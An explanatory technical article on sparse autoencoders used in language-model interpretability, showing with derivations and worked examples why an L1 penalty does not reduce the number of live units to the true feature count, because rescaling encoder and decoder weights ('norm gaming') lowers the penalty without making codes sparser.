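# Why an L1 penalty does not reduce a sparse autoencoder to the true number of features, and how decoder norms let it be evaded

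## What is a sparse autoencoder supposed to count?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. Its input is a vector of activations, the numbers that a layer of the larger network produces while processing text. Its output approximates that vector by combining a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to help work out what a trained network computes. Single neurons are a poor starting point for this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

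Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The encoder turns it into a code f with m entries,

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),

where W_e is a matrix with m rows, b_e is a vector of biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of x,

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

A unit is one hidden neuron of the autoencoder, which many papers call a "latent" or "learned feature". Unit i has one row of W_e, one entry of b_e and one column of W_d, written d_i. The row and the bias entry determine how strongly the unit activates on a given input, and d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it activates. The number of units, m, is the width.

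Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise the average over inputs of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m).

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. (The L1 norm is a sum of absolute values, but ReLU activations are never negative, so the plain sum is the same.) *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) still uses this form of the loss, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call TopK the most popular choice now. A TopK encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a penalty.

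### Why so many units, and what they are meant to find

An ordinary autoencoder has fewer hidden units than inputs, because its purpose is compression. Sparse autoencoders for language models usually have more. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two features can share a single dimension if they point in opposite directions and rarely occur together. A positive value then indicates one feature and a negative value the other, and a pair of ReLU units can read both. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the two features get sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the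 variance of both, while any linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary therefore has to be wide, because there may be far more features than dimensions, and only a few units should activate on any one input, because superposition works only for features that are mostly absent. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that because language models learn so many concepts, an autoencoder must be very large to recover all the relevant ones.

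How large is "enough" depends on the number of features, which is known exactly in synthetic data. The experimenter draws a set of directions, which are the true features, and builds each data point by picking a few of them, multiplying each by a random positive strength and adding them up. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 100 random unit vectors in 50 dimensions, with exactly 5 active per sample and a constant offset added. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a similar method with about 16,000 features. The number of true features can still exceed the number that any method could recover, because no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

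Nobody put the features into a language model, so a "true feature" there is a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they take the recurrence of similar features in separately trained models as a sign that the features are more than an accident of one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for autoencoders trained on real transformers and on transformers with random weights, so a good score does not prove that the transformer learned the features the autoencoder found. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early post from an AI safety company, suggests that a feature in real data might be a spread of directions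 rather than a single one, in which case "the number of features" would have no exact value.

### L1, L0 and the live count

A code can be called "sparse" in several senses. The L1 sum is the total of the activations on one input. L0 is the number of units active on that input, whatever their strength. People usually report both as averages over many inputs. The live count is the number of units that activate on at least one input in a stated sample, so it describes the dataset as a whole. Units that activate on none of those inputs are dead.

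The table holds two invented codes, A and B, for four inputs and six units.

| Code and input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | L1 sum | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A, input 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| A, input 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, input 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B, input 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
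| B, input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, input 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In code A, inputs 1 and 2 have the same L1 sum but different L0s, and inputs 1 and 3 have the same L0 but different L1 sums. Codes A and B have the same L1 sum and L0 on every input, and both have an average L0 of 2. But A has a live count of 3, because units 4 to 6 are dead, and B has a live count of 6.

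A little notation makes the relationship plain. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which unit i is active (Bricken and colleagues call this its density), and let a_i be its average activation on those inputs. Then

- average L0 = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m
- average L1 sum = p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2 + … + p_m a_m
- live count = the number of units with p_i > 0.

A unit that activates on one input in a million adds a millionth to the average L0 but 1 to the count of live units. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) makes the same distinction, noting that a representation can be sparse on every sample either because most of its units are dead or because all of them activate, but only a few at a time.

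The live count also depends on how many tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) are sampled, so it means little without the sample size. Bricken and colleagues found clusters of units that activate on about one token in ten million. Such a unit will most likely look dead in a sample of a million tokens and alive in a sample of a hundred million. Conjecture used a different sample, counting a unit as dead if it had not activated over a set number of recent training batches.

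Dead units, whose ReLU outputs zero on every input, tend to stay dead because no gradient flows back through them. Many researchers regard them as wasted capacity. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of units that had stopped activating, pointing them at data the autoencoder reconstructed badly, and found that this improved the results. Resetting is sensible if the aim is to find more features at a given width, but the number of live units in an autoencoder trained this way partly reflects the resets.

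### Why penalise L1 when the goal is a low L0?

Gradient descent cannot use λ times L0, the most direct penalty on the number of active units, because the gradient of L0 is zero wherever it is defined. Lowering an activation from 0.50 to 0.49 does not change L0, which jumps only when the activation reaches zero. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ for every active unit, whether its activation is large or tiny, so gradient descent can use it to lower activations.

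Finding the sparsest code directly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. With 100 known directions and 5 active, a single input has 75,287,520 possible sets of five. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the L1 loss as the classical convex relaxation of this problem, a smoother substitute that one hopes has the same solution.

Why should the substitute produce exact zeros, and not just small numbers? Take a single unit whose decoder column has length 1, and an input that lies along that column with strength a. The best activation minimises (a − f)² + λf over f ≥ 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2, and if a is below λ/2 the best choice is f = 0. Weak evidence for a unit therefore switches it off completely. A squared penalty, λf², would give f = a/(1 + λ), which shrinks but never reaches zero. (The L1 solution has its own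 cost, since an activation that survives comes out λ/2 too small.)

When several directions are available, minimising L1 can also select the right ones. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions has the columns d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (1, 1)/√2, all of length 1, and the input is (1, 1). Units 1 and 2 together reconstruct it perfectly with activations of 1 each, for an L1 sum of 2. Unit 3 does so alone with an activation of √2, about 1.41. Mixtures of the two codes fall in between, so the code with the lowest L1 sum also has the lowest L0. This result depends on the columns having equal lengths. If d_3 were half as long, unit 3 would need an activation of about 2.83, and the two-unit code would have the lower L1 sum.

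Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, establishes when a sparse code can be recovered. Recovery requires the sparse code to be unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition for uniqueness in terms of the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, a code with at most k active units is unique. If two different codes of this kind gave the same x, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k.

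The better-known condition is the restricted isometry property, which Nelson and colleagues trace to work by Candès and co-authors in 2005. For a dictionary D and some small δ, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. In other words, any small group of columns must be close to orthogonal and close to length 1. Under conditions of this kind, minimising L1 provably recovers the sparse code, and Conjecture pointed to a textbook proof of such a result to explain why its autoencoders might find true features.

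But these theorems assume the dictionary is known, and an autoencoder has to learn it. The plain loss also leaves the column lengths free, so it can be lowered trivially by scaling the dictionary up and the code down. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, sets every column to length 1 in his analysis to prevent this. Nelson and colleagues add that it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders learn dictionaries that satisfy the classical conditions. They also doubt that the encoder can compute the codes well enough. The theorems concern a procedure that optimises each code separately, whereas the encoder computes each code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Earlier work needed a specialised recurrent network to do this well, even with a known dictionary.

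Learned dictionaries have some guarantees under narrower assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when the autoencoder has at least as many units as there are features, the features are so sparse that practically only one is active at a time, and no two feature directions have a positive overlap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that, under its conditions, the data determine a minimal set of features even when the number of features is unknown. So a correct count exists for suitable data, but that doesn't mean gradient descent on an L1 penalty will find it.

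### The expectation

An L1 penalty does not reduce a sparse autoencoder to the true number of features, though many people have assumed that it does. They reason that if the autoencoder has more units than there are true features, each feature needs one unit for good reconstruction. A second unit for the same feature would not improve the reconstruction, but any activation in it would add to the penalty. Training should therefore push the spare unit to zero on every input, leaving it dead.

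Conjecture reasoned that a dictionary that is too large would learn the true features, and the L1 penalty would leave several of the other units dead. If any features were repeated, all but the most accurate copy would probably die too. The post therefore proposed dead units as one of three signs for choosing the width and λ when the true features are unknown. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) still makes this argument, stating that L1 "suppresses the redundant copy" because the copy adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction.

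If this is right, the number of live units after training measures the number of true features. A researcher could train an autoencoder with more units than it needs and count the ones still alive. With 100 true features and 400 units, 100 should be alive and 300 dead. This argument assumes that the autoencoder can lower its penalty only by making the code sparser, and that sharing a feature between two units is penalized more than leaving it to one.

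## How can the penalty fall without the code becoming sparser?

If the decoder columns d_i can have any length, an autoencoder can lower its L1 penalty without changing which units are active. The penalty depends only on the activations f_i, but the reconstruction depends on the products f_i d_i. Halving a unit's activations and doubling the length of its decoder column halves its penalty and leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged.

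To derive this, write w_i for unit i's row of the encoder matrix and b_i for its bias. Its activation is

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

and it adds f_i d_i to the reconstruction. Now pick any number c above 0 and

- multiply w_i by c
- multiply b_i by c
- divide d_i by c.

A positive factor never changes the sign of a number, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for every z. The new activation is

ReLU(c w_i · x + c b_i) = c f_i,

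and the new contribution is (c f_i)(d_i / c) = f_i d_i, the same vector as before. This holds on every input, so the squared error doesn't change. The new activation is positive exactly when the old one was, so L0 and the live count don't change either. But the unit's share of the penalty goes from λf_i to cλf_i, which is smaller whenever c is below 1.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 on some input, its decoder column has length 1, and λ is 0.1.

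| c | Activation | Decoder norm | Activation × norm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.002 |

Multiplying each activation f_i by a constant c between 0 and 1, and dividing its decoder column d_i by c, lowers the L1 penalty without making the code sparser. This is called norm gaming. At c = 0.01, the penalty is a hundredth of what it was, but the autoencoder reconstructs every input in the same way with the same units. The decoder norm, ‖d_i‖, is the Euclidean length of the column. Its product with the activation, f_i‖d_i‖, is the normalised activation, which measures the size of the unit's contribution and doesn't change under the rescaling.

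Raising λ doesn't prevent norm gaming. The effective penalty per unit of normalised activation is λ/‖d_i‖, so it stays the same if λ and the decoder norms both grow tenfold.

Rescaling alone leaves L0 where it was, but it makes a denser code more attractive afterwards. With a decoder column of length 1, a unit switches off when the strength a of the input along that column is below λ/2. If the column has length r, the loss is (a − rf)² + λf, and the best normalised activation is

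rf = a − λ/(2r).

With λ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05 for a column of length 1 and 0.0005 for a column of length 100, so lengthening the column lets much weaker inputs activate the unit. It also makes the reconstruction more accurate. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single feature of strength 1 that an autoencoder with λ = 1 reconstructs as 1/2. By the formula above, a column of length 100 would raise that to 0.995. Longer columns can therefore reduce both terms of the loss.

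### Sparse and dense codes end up costing almost the same

An input in nine dimensions whose entries are all 1/3 has length 1. One autoencoder has a unit whose decoder column points along this input, and it reconstructs the input exactly with a single activation of 1. Another has one unit for each of the nine axes and reconstructs the input exactly with nine activations of 1/3. All the decoder columns have length 1. The L1 sums are 1 and 3, so the penalty is λ for the sparse code and 3λ for the other.

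If both autoencoders rescale all their units by c, the penalties become λc and 3λc, and the gap is 2λc. With λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.2 at c = 1 and 0.002 at c = 0.01. The ratio is still 3 to 1, so the sparse code would have the lower loss if both codes were exact and had the same c. But trained autoencoders don't reconstruct exactly, so the squared error also affects which code has the lower loss. Suppose the dense code's squared error is lower by 0.01. Then the sparse code's loss is lower by 0.19 at c = 1, but the dense code's loss is lower by 0.008 at c = 0.01.

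The two autoencoders can also have different values of c. The dense code at c = 0.01 has a lower penalty (0.003) than the sparse code at c = 1 (0.1). So a lower L1 penalty isn't evidence of a sparser code unless you also know the decoder norms.

The same factor weakens the argument that the penalty makes spare units die. When decoder norms are free, a spare unit adds only c times as much to the penalty as it would with fixed norms, so even a tiny improvement in reconstruction outweighs that addition.

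### The loss has no minimum

Take any autoencoder with at least one live unit and rescale all its units by a c slightly below 1. The squared error stays the same and the penalty falls, so the original autoencoder was not at a minimum of the loss, not even a local one. At c = 1 the slope of the loss with respect to c is λ times the average L1 sum, which is positive as long as anything activates. The only autoencoders that can sit at a minimum are those with no live units, which output the same vector b_d for every input. (The slope may be gentle, so a training run can end long before the norms become large.)

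The penalty can be made arbitrarily small at any level of squared error, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to the lowest squared error the autoencoder can achieve, whatever the value of λ. If the autoencoder is wide enough, that lowest error is zero, and a code whose loss approaches zero is easy to write down.

Let the input have n entries and let the autoencoder have at least 2n units. Write e_j for the vector with a 1 in entry j and zeros elsewhere. Give each entry j a pair of units:

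- a plus unit with encoder row c e_j, bias 0 and decoder column e_j / c
- a minus unit with encoder row −c e_j, bias 0 and decoder column −e_j / c.

Set the decoder bias and the weights of any leftover units to zero. If x_j is 3, the plus unit has an activation of 3c and adds 3 to entry j of the reconstruction, while the minus unit receives −3c and outputs zero. If x_j is −3, the plus unit outputs zero and the minus unit adds −3. The autoencoder reconstructs every possible input exactly, and its loss on x is

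λc(|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|).

The loss approaches zero as c does, but never reaches it. A loss of exactly zero would require every activation to be zero on every input. The output would then always be b_d, which could match every input only if all the inputs were identical. The loss therefore has an infimum (greatest lower bound) of zero but no minimum.

For n = 256, this code uses 512 units. An input with no zero entries activates one unit of each pair, so L0 is 256. If every entry of the input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, all 512 units are live, whether the data has 100 true features or 10,000. In an autoencoder with 4,096 units, the other 3,584 would be dead, and a researcher who took the live count for the number of features would report 512, which reflects only the dimension of the input.

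With the norms fixed at 1, this code would incur a large L1 penalty. For an input with a single true feature of strength 1, a code with a unit for that feature has an L1 sum of 1. For the plus-and-minus code, the L1 sum is the sum of the absolute values of the feature direction's entries, which for a random direction in 256 dimensions is about √(2 × 256/π), or 12.8. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 1.28. At c = 0.001, they shrink to 0.0001 and 0.00128, a difference of only 0.00118.

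If the entries of x are bounded, n units are enough. Let B be larger than the absolute value of any entry. Suppose unit j has encoder row c e_j, bias cB and decoder column e_j / c, and every entry of the decoder bias is −B. The input to each ReLU is then always positive, so unit j contributes x_j + B and the decoder bias removes the B. For n = 256, this code has a live count and an L0 of 256, and its loss also goes to zero as c does. The loss of a code with one unit per true feature goes to zero in the same way wherever the encoder can compute that code exactly. The loss therefore has the same limit for many different live counts, including the right one and very wrong ones.

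These codes are constructions, and training may not find them. It does find identity maps in a related case. Goroshin and LeCun (2013), in *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, trained autoencoders whose activation function is linear up to a limit and flat beyond it. Without a penalty on the hidden units, these learned the identity function on every dataset by keeping activations small enough to stay in the linear range. Their activation function wasn't ReLU, and their encoder and decoder shared weights, so this is only weak evidence about how an L1-trained sparse autoencoder will behave.

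### Where the problem was first noticed

The problem predates sparse autoencoders for language models. It comes from sparse coding, which learns a dictionary without an encoder. Sparse coding methods optimise the code for each input directly, so nothing stops the code's values from shrinking as the dictionary vectors get longer.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) fitted 192 dictionary vectors to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. The length of each vector was adjusted during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal, according to the caption of the main results figure. This controls the scale by constraining the coefficients rather than the lengths of the dictionary vectors. Coefficients with a fixed variance can't all shrink towards zero.

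Olshausen (1996) wrote in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* that the dictionary vectors "will grow without bound" unless something limits their growth. He called normalising them "rather ad hoc" in comparison with a limit he had derived from probability theory. If each coefficient is uncertain, with variance σ_i², the expected squared error gains a term σ_i²‖d_i‖² for each dictionary vector, because an error in a coefficient changes the reconstruction more when it multiplies a longer vector. This term penalises growth. In preliminary tests he fitted these variances but still kept the vectors normalised, and he saw no significant difference in the solutions.

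Hoyer pointed out in *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002) that as the dictionary norms grow and the code shrinks toward zero, the penalty stops affecting the solution, which then depends only on the squared error.

In one experiment, Hoyer made images of 3 by 3 pixels from ten features: six single bars (three horizontal and three vertical) and four double bars. With unit-length columns and an L1 penalty, a dictionary of ten vectors recovered all ten features. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises only the squared error and requires every entry to be zero or more, failed to find all ten at any dictionary size. With ten vectors it didn't even find all the single bars. Hoyer explains that a double bar is the sum of two single bars, so six vectors already reconstruct every image perfectly and adding more can't reduce the error. A separate vector for a double bar only improves the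 objective if there is a penalty on the code. Since free norms remove the effect of the penalty, an L1 objective with free norms should fail in the same way. The experiment doesn't test whether spare vectors die, because Hoyer gave his method exactly ten vectors for the ten features.

Rescaling is harmless in plain non-negative matrix factorisation, because the squared error doesn't depend on how the scale is divided between the dictionary and the code. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* therefore sets one of the two norms to 1 purely for convenience. Rescaling becomes a problem when the objective also contains a penalty that depends on the scale of the code.

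Later work on dictionary learning treats a limit on column length as routine. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) notes that with arbitrarily long dictionary vectors the coefficients can be arbitrarily small, which makes the problem trivial, and that an upper bound on length is therefore standard practice. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) adds that an upper bound has the same effect as an exact length, because the best dictionary always reaches the bound. The paper leaves the proof to the reader, but it follows from the rescaling. If a column in use were shorter than the bound, one could lengthen it, shrink its coefficients to match and get a lower penalty. (The paper prints the scaling factor for the dictionary as lying between 0 and 1. This looks like a slip, since the penalty falls only when the factor is above 1.)

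Unlike in sparse coding, the code in an autoencoder has to be computed by an encoder, so it can shrink only if the encoder can produce the smaller version. A ReLU encoder with free weights can do this exactly, as the derivation showed. Goroshin and LeCun pointed out the problem for autoencoders in 2013, calling it "scale ambiguity". Their own penalty was equivalent to L1 for some activation functions, including ReLU, so they expected it to have the same ambiguity. To address this, they reset the decoder columns to length 1 after every ten gradient updates.

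This remedy was already standard when researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the rescaling and, following Bricken and colleagues, fix every decoder column at length 1. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) restate the ambiguity and ask researchers to record decoder norms when they compare autoencoders, because an activation of 2 may represent contributions of very different sizes in two autoencoders whose norms differ.

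### Which other penalties have this flaw?

Replacing L1 with a different function of the activations usually doesn't help. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider penalties that fall continuously to their minimum as the activations go to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, they show that with a linear decoder, shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate can bring any such penalty arbitrarily close to its minimum. Extra nonlinear layers in the decoder generally don't remove the problem, they add, because later weights can still grow to make up for a smaller code.

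In 1996, Olshausen and Field tried |f|, log(1 + f²) and −exp(−f²) as penalties on an activation f. Adding 1 to the last makes its minimum zero without changing which code is best. The table compares the three penalties with an exact count of active units, for a unit whose activation starts at 2.

| Penalty on one unit | c = 1 (activation 2) | c = 0.01 (activation 0.02) | c = 0.0001 (activation 0.0002) |
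|---|---|---|---|
| f (L1) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| log(1 + f²) | 1.61 | 0.0004 | 0.00000004 |
| 1 − exp(−f²) | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.00000004 |
| 1 if f is above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty 1 − exp(−f²) is close to 1 for any activation above 2, so it nearly counts active features when activations are large. It still falls to zero, faster than L1 does, when activations are scaled down and decoder weights are scaled up to compensate. A closer approximation to L0 therefore doesn't prevent this evasion if it is continuous at zero.

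Shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoder weights doesn't lower an L0 penalty, because L0 counts every nonzero activation equally, however small. With a penalty of λ times L0, the plus-and-minus code for n = 256 incurs 256λ per input, and a code with five active units incurs 5λ, whatever the decoder norms are. Lu and colleagues give an objective of this kind with no restriction on the decoder weights. As λ becomes small, minimising it amounts to finding the exact reconstruction with the fewest active units per input. They present it as an ideal for comparison, because gradient descent can't minimise it.

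A TopK encoder is also immune, since it has no penalty to evade. Multiplying all the activations by the same c leaves their order unchanged, so the same k units stay active. Rescaling only some of the units can change which ones are among the k largest, but it can't make more than k of them active. With k = 5, the plus-and-minus code could keep only five of the 256 entries of an input and would reconstruct most inputs badly. Lu and colleagues object that a TopK encoder must use the same k for simple and complicated inputs.

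## How far does training actually exploit this?

Gradient descent tends to shrink the encoder weights and lengthen the decoder column of every unit that activates. How much they change depends on the optimiser and the length of training, and with plain gradient descent the change can be very slow. There is little direct evidence of how much they change in autoencoders trained on language models.

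### The drift equation

The effective penalty on unit i, per unit of normalised activation, is λ/‖d_i‖. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.2 for a decoder column of length 0.5 and 0.025 for a column of length 4. If the norms are free, the effective penalty can therefore differ between units, and it weakens as a unit's column grows.

We can work out whether the decoder columns grow under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The derivation below assumes that the loss is averaged over all the data, the decoder norms are unconstrained, and there is no weight decay (a penalty on the weights).

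Let L be the whole loss, and let f̄_i be the mean activation of unit i over all inputs, including those where it is zero. Rescaling the unit by c multiplies w_i and b_i by c and divides d_i by c. The squared error doesn't change, so its slope with respect to c is zero. The unit's penalty becomes cλf̄_i, which has a slope of λf̄_i. Writing the slope of L at c = 1 in terms of the gradients gives

w_i · ∂L/∂w_i + b_i ∂L/∂b_i − d_i · ∂L/∂d_i = λf̄_i.

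Under gradient flow, the left side is minus half the rate at which ‖w_i‖² + b_i² − ‖d_i‖² changes. So

½ d/dt (‖w_i‖² + b_i² − ‖d_i‖²) = −λf̄_i.

The squared error cancels out of this equation, so if λ is zero, the difference between the squared encoder norm (including the bias) and the squared decoder norm never changes. If λ is positive, the difference keeps falling for as long as the unit activates on any input, and it falls fastest for the units with the highest mean activation.

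The equation only constrains the difference, so it would also hold if the encoder shrank and the decoder column stayed the same length. We also need the squared error to determine how the column's length changes.

### One unit, followed through training

Take an autoencoder with one unit, no biases and a single input equal to 1. Call the encoder weight a and the decoder weight d. As long as a is positive, the loss is

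(1 − ad)² + λa.

Suppose a = d = 1 and λ = 0.1, so that the reconstruction is perfect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty lowers a to 0.99 on the first step of gradient descent, and d stays at 1. The reconstruction is now 0.99, which is slightly too small, so on the second step the squared error pushes both a and d up. The penalty on a outweighs this push, and a falls to 0.982. But d has no penalty, so it rises to 1.002. Each time the penalty shrinks the activation, the decoder grows to make up part of the difference, and no penalty shrinks it again.

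Under gradient flow, the drift equation for this unit is ½ d/dt (a² − d²) = −λa. When λ is small, the product ad stays close to 1 (within about 3 percent for λ = 0.1), so a can be replaced by 1/d. This gives

(d² + 1/d²) × (rate of change of d) = λ,

and integrating from d = 1 at time 0 gives

d³/3 − 1/d = λt − 2/3.

For large t, the 1/d and the 2/3 hardly matter, and d grows like (3λt)^(1/3). The table gives solutions for λ = 0.1.

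| Time t | Decoder weight d | Activation (about 1/d) | Effective penalty λ/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 8.4 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 20,000 | 18.2 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |

By time 200, the effective penalty has fallen to about a quarter of its initial value. After that, each halving takes about seven times as long as all the training before it. The drift slows because it depends on the activation, which is also shrinking.

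A larger λ makes the column grow faster. At late times the effective penalty is about (λ²/3t)^(1/3), so raising λ eightfold raises the effective penalty only fourfold. In this example a larger λ does help, but by less than its size suggests. (The previous section's result that raising λ doesn't help assumed that the norms could grow in proportion to it, and a training run of limited length may not get that far.)

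In plain gradient descent, the time t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A typical schedule for a sparse autoencoder gives a small t. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, suggests a learning rate of 0.00005 and 200,000 steps, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero over the last fifth of training. The learning rates over all steps add up to t = 9, when the decoder weight in the example is only 1.41 and the effective penalty is still 0.071. Plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate of 0.00005 would need 4 million steps to reach t = 200.

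### Adam can drift much faster

Anthropic's schedule is for the Adam optimiser. To set the size of each step, Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. If a gradient keeps the same sign and about the same size, the ratio is close to ±1 and the parameter moves by about the learning rate, even if the gradient is tiny. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) gives the learning rate as the approximate limit on how far one Adam step moves a weight, citing the paper that introduced Adam.

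The drift equation doesn't hold under Adam, because Adam rescales the encoder's and decoder's gradients by different amounts. In the one-unit example, the reconstruction stays slightly below 1, so the gradient always pushes d upwards, and Adam raises d by nearly the full learning rate at each step. On Anthropic's schedule, d would go from 1 to about 10 and the effective penalty would fall to about 0.01. At a constant learning rate of 0.00005, d would reach 3.9 after about 58,000 steps, compared with 4 million for plain gradient descent.

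A real decoder column has many entries, and Adam can move them all at once. If a column has 256 entries of equal size and each grows by the learning rate, the column's length grows by √256 = 16 times the learning rate. At that pace, the length would go from 1 to 3.9 in about 3,600 steps. That pace is a limit, and real training will usually be slower because each gradient comes from a random batch. If the random variation in a gradient is ten times its mean, the average Adam step in the direction of the mean is about a tenth of the learning rate.

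Adam also reduces the advantage that frequently active units have in the drift equation. Suppose a unit activates on one token in 400,000 and each batch has 4,096 tokens, so the unit receives a gradient in about one batch in 100. Under plain gradient descent, it drifts about 100 times more slowly than a unit with an equally large gradient in every batch. Adam divides the mean gradient, which is 100 times smaller, by the root mean square, which is only 10 times smaller, so the unit drifts about 10 times more slowly. Rare units can therefore evade the penalty too, given a long enough run.

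All these figures are derived from simplified cases, not measured. They suggest that an Adam run of ordinary length is long enough for norm gaming to matter, but they don't show that it happens in any particular autoencoder.

### Longer columns can keep units alive or kill them

As the effective penalty shrinks, a unit can stay active while removing less error. The cutoff from the previous section is λ/(2‖d_i‖). With λ = 0.1, it is 0.05 for a column of length 1 and about 0.013 for a column of length 3.9. Suppose a spare unit could remove a leftover error of 0.03 along its column. At length 1, its best activation is zero. At length 3.9, its best normalised activation is about 0.017, so the unit stays active because it reduces the squared error, even though the data may contain no feature for it. If many columns grow this way, the penalty removes few of their units, and the live count can stay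 far above the number of true features.

But the fading penalty can't revive a unit that has already died, and units can die early in training, before the columns have had time to grow. In the one-unit example, suppose both weights start small. While the reconstruction ad is close to zero, the encoder weight a changes at a rate of about 2d − λ and the decoder weight d at about 2a. Solving these equations shows that the unit survives if the starting values of a and d add up to more than λ/2, and dies if they add up to less.

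With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. A unit that starts with both weights at 0.04 survives and can then drift towards a long column. A unit that starts with both at 0.02 dies at about t = 0.4, when its column is only 0.028 long. If the decoder weight had been fixed at 1, the same unit would have survived with its encoder weight starting at 0.02. So when columns start very short, letting their norms vary can reduce the number of live units.

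Free norms also affect competition between units. Suppose two units activate on the same inputs and have columns that point in the same direction, with lengths 4 and 2. With λ = 0.1, their effective penalties per unit of normalised activation are 0.025 and 0.05. Moving a normalised activation of 0.5 from the shorter column to the longer one leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers the penalty by 0.0125. The penalty is lowest when only the unit with the longer column activates, which leaves the other unit dead. If the columns had equal lengths, moving activation between them would not change the penalty.

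Unconstrained decoder norms can therefore either raise or lower the number of live units. They weaken the L1 pressure on spare units whose decoder columns have grown, but they also give units with long columns an advantage over units with short ones.

Adam can also kill units more directly. Norton points out that if the changes to all of a unit's encoder weights push in the same direction, they add up, and one step moves the unit's input by about the learning rate times the number of weights. For 256 inputs of size about 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 per step. Norton trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, at this learning rate, after shifting the data so that its mean lay four or eight times further from zero relative to its spread. Most of the units that ended up dead had started alive, and they mostly died within the first 50 steps. Units that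 die this early have little time for their decoder columns to grow and relieve the penalty.

### Training with and without a norm constraint

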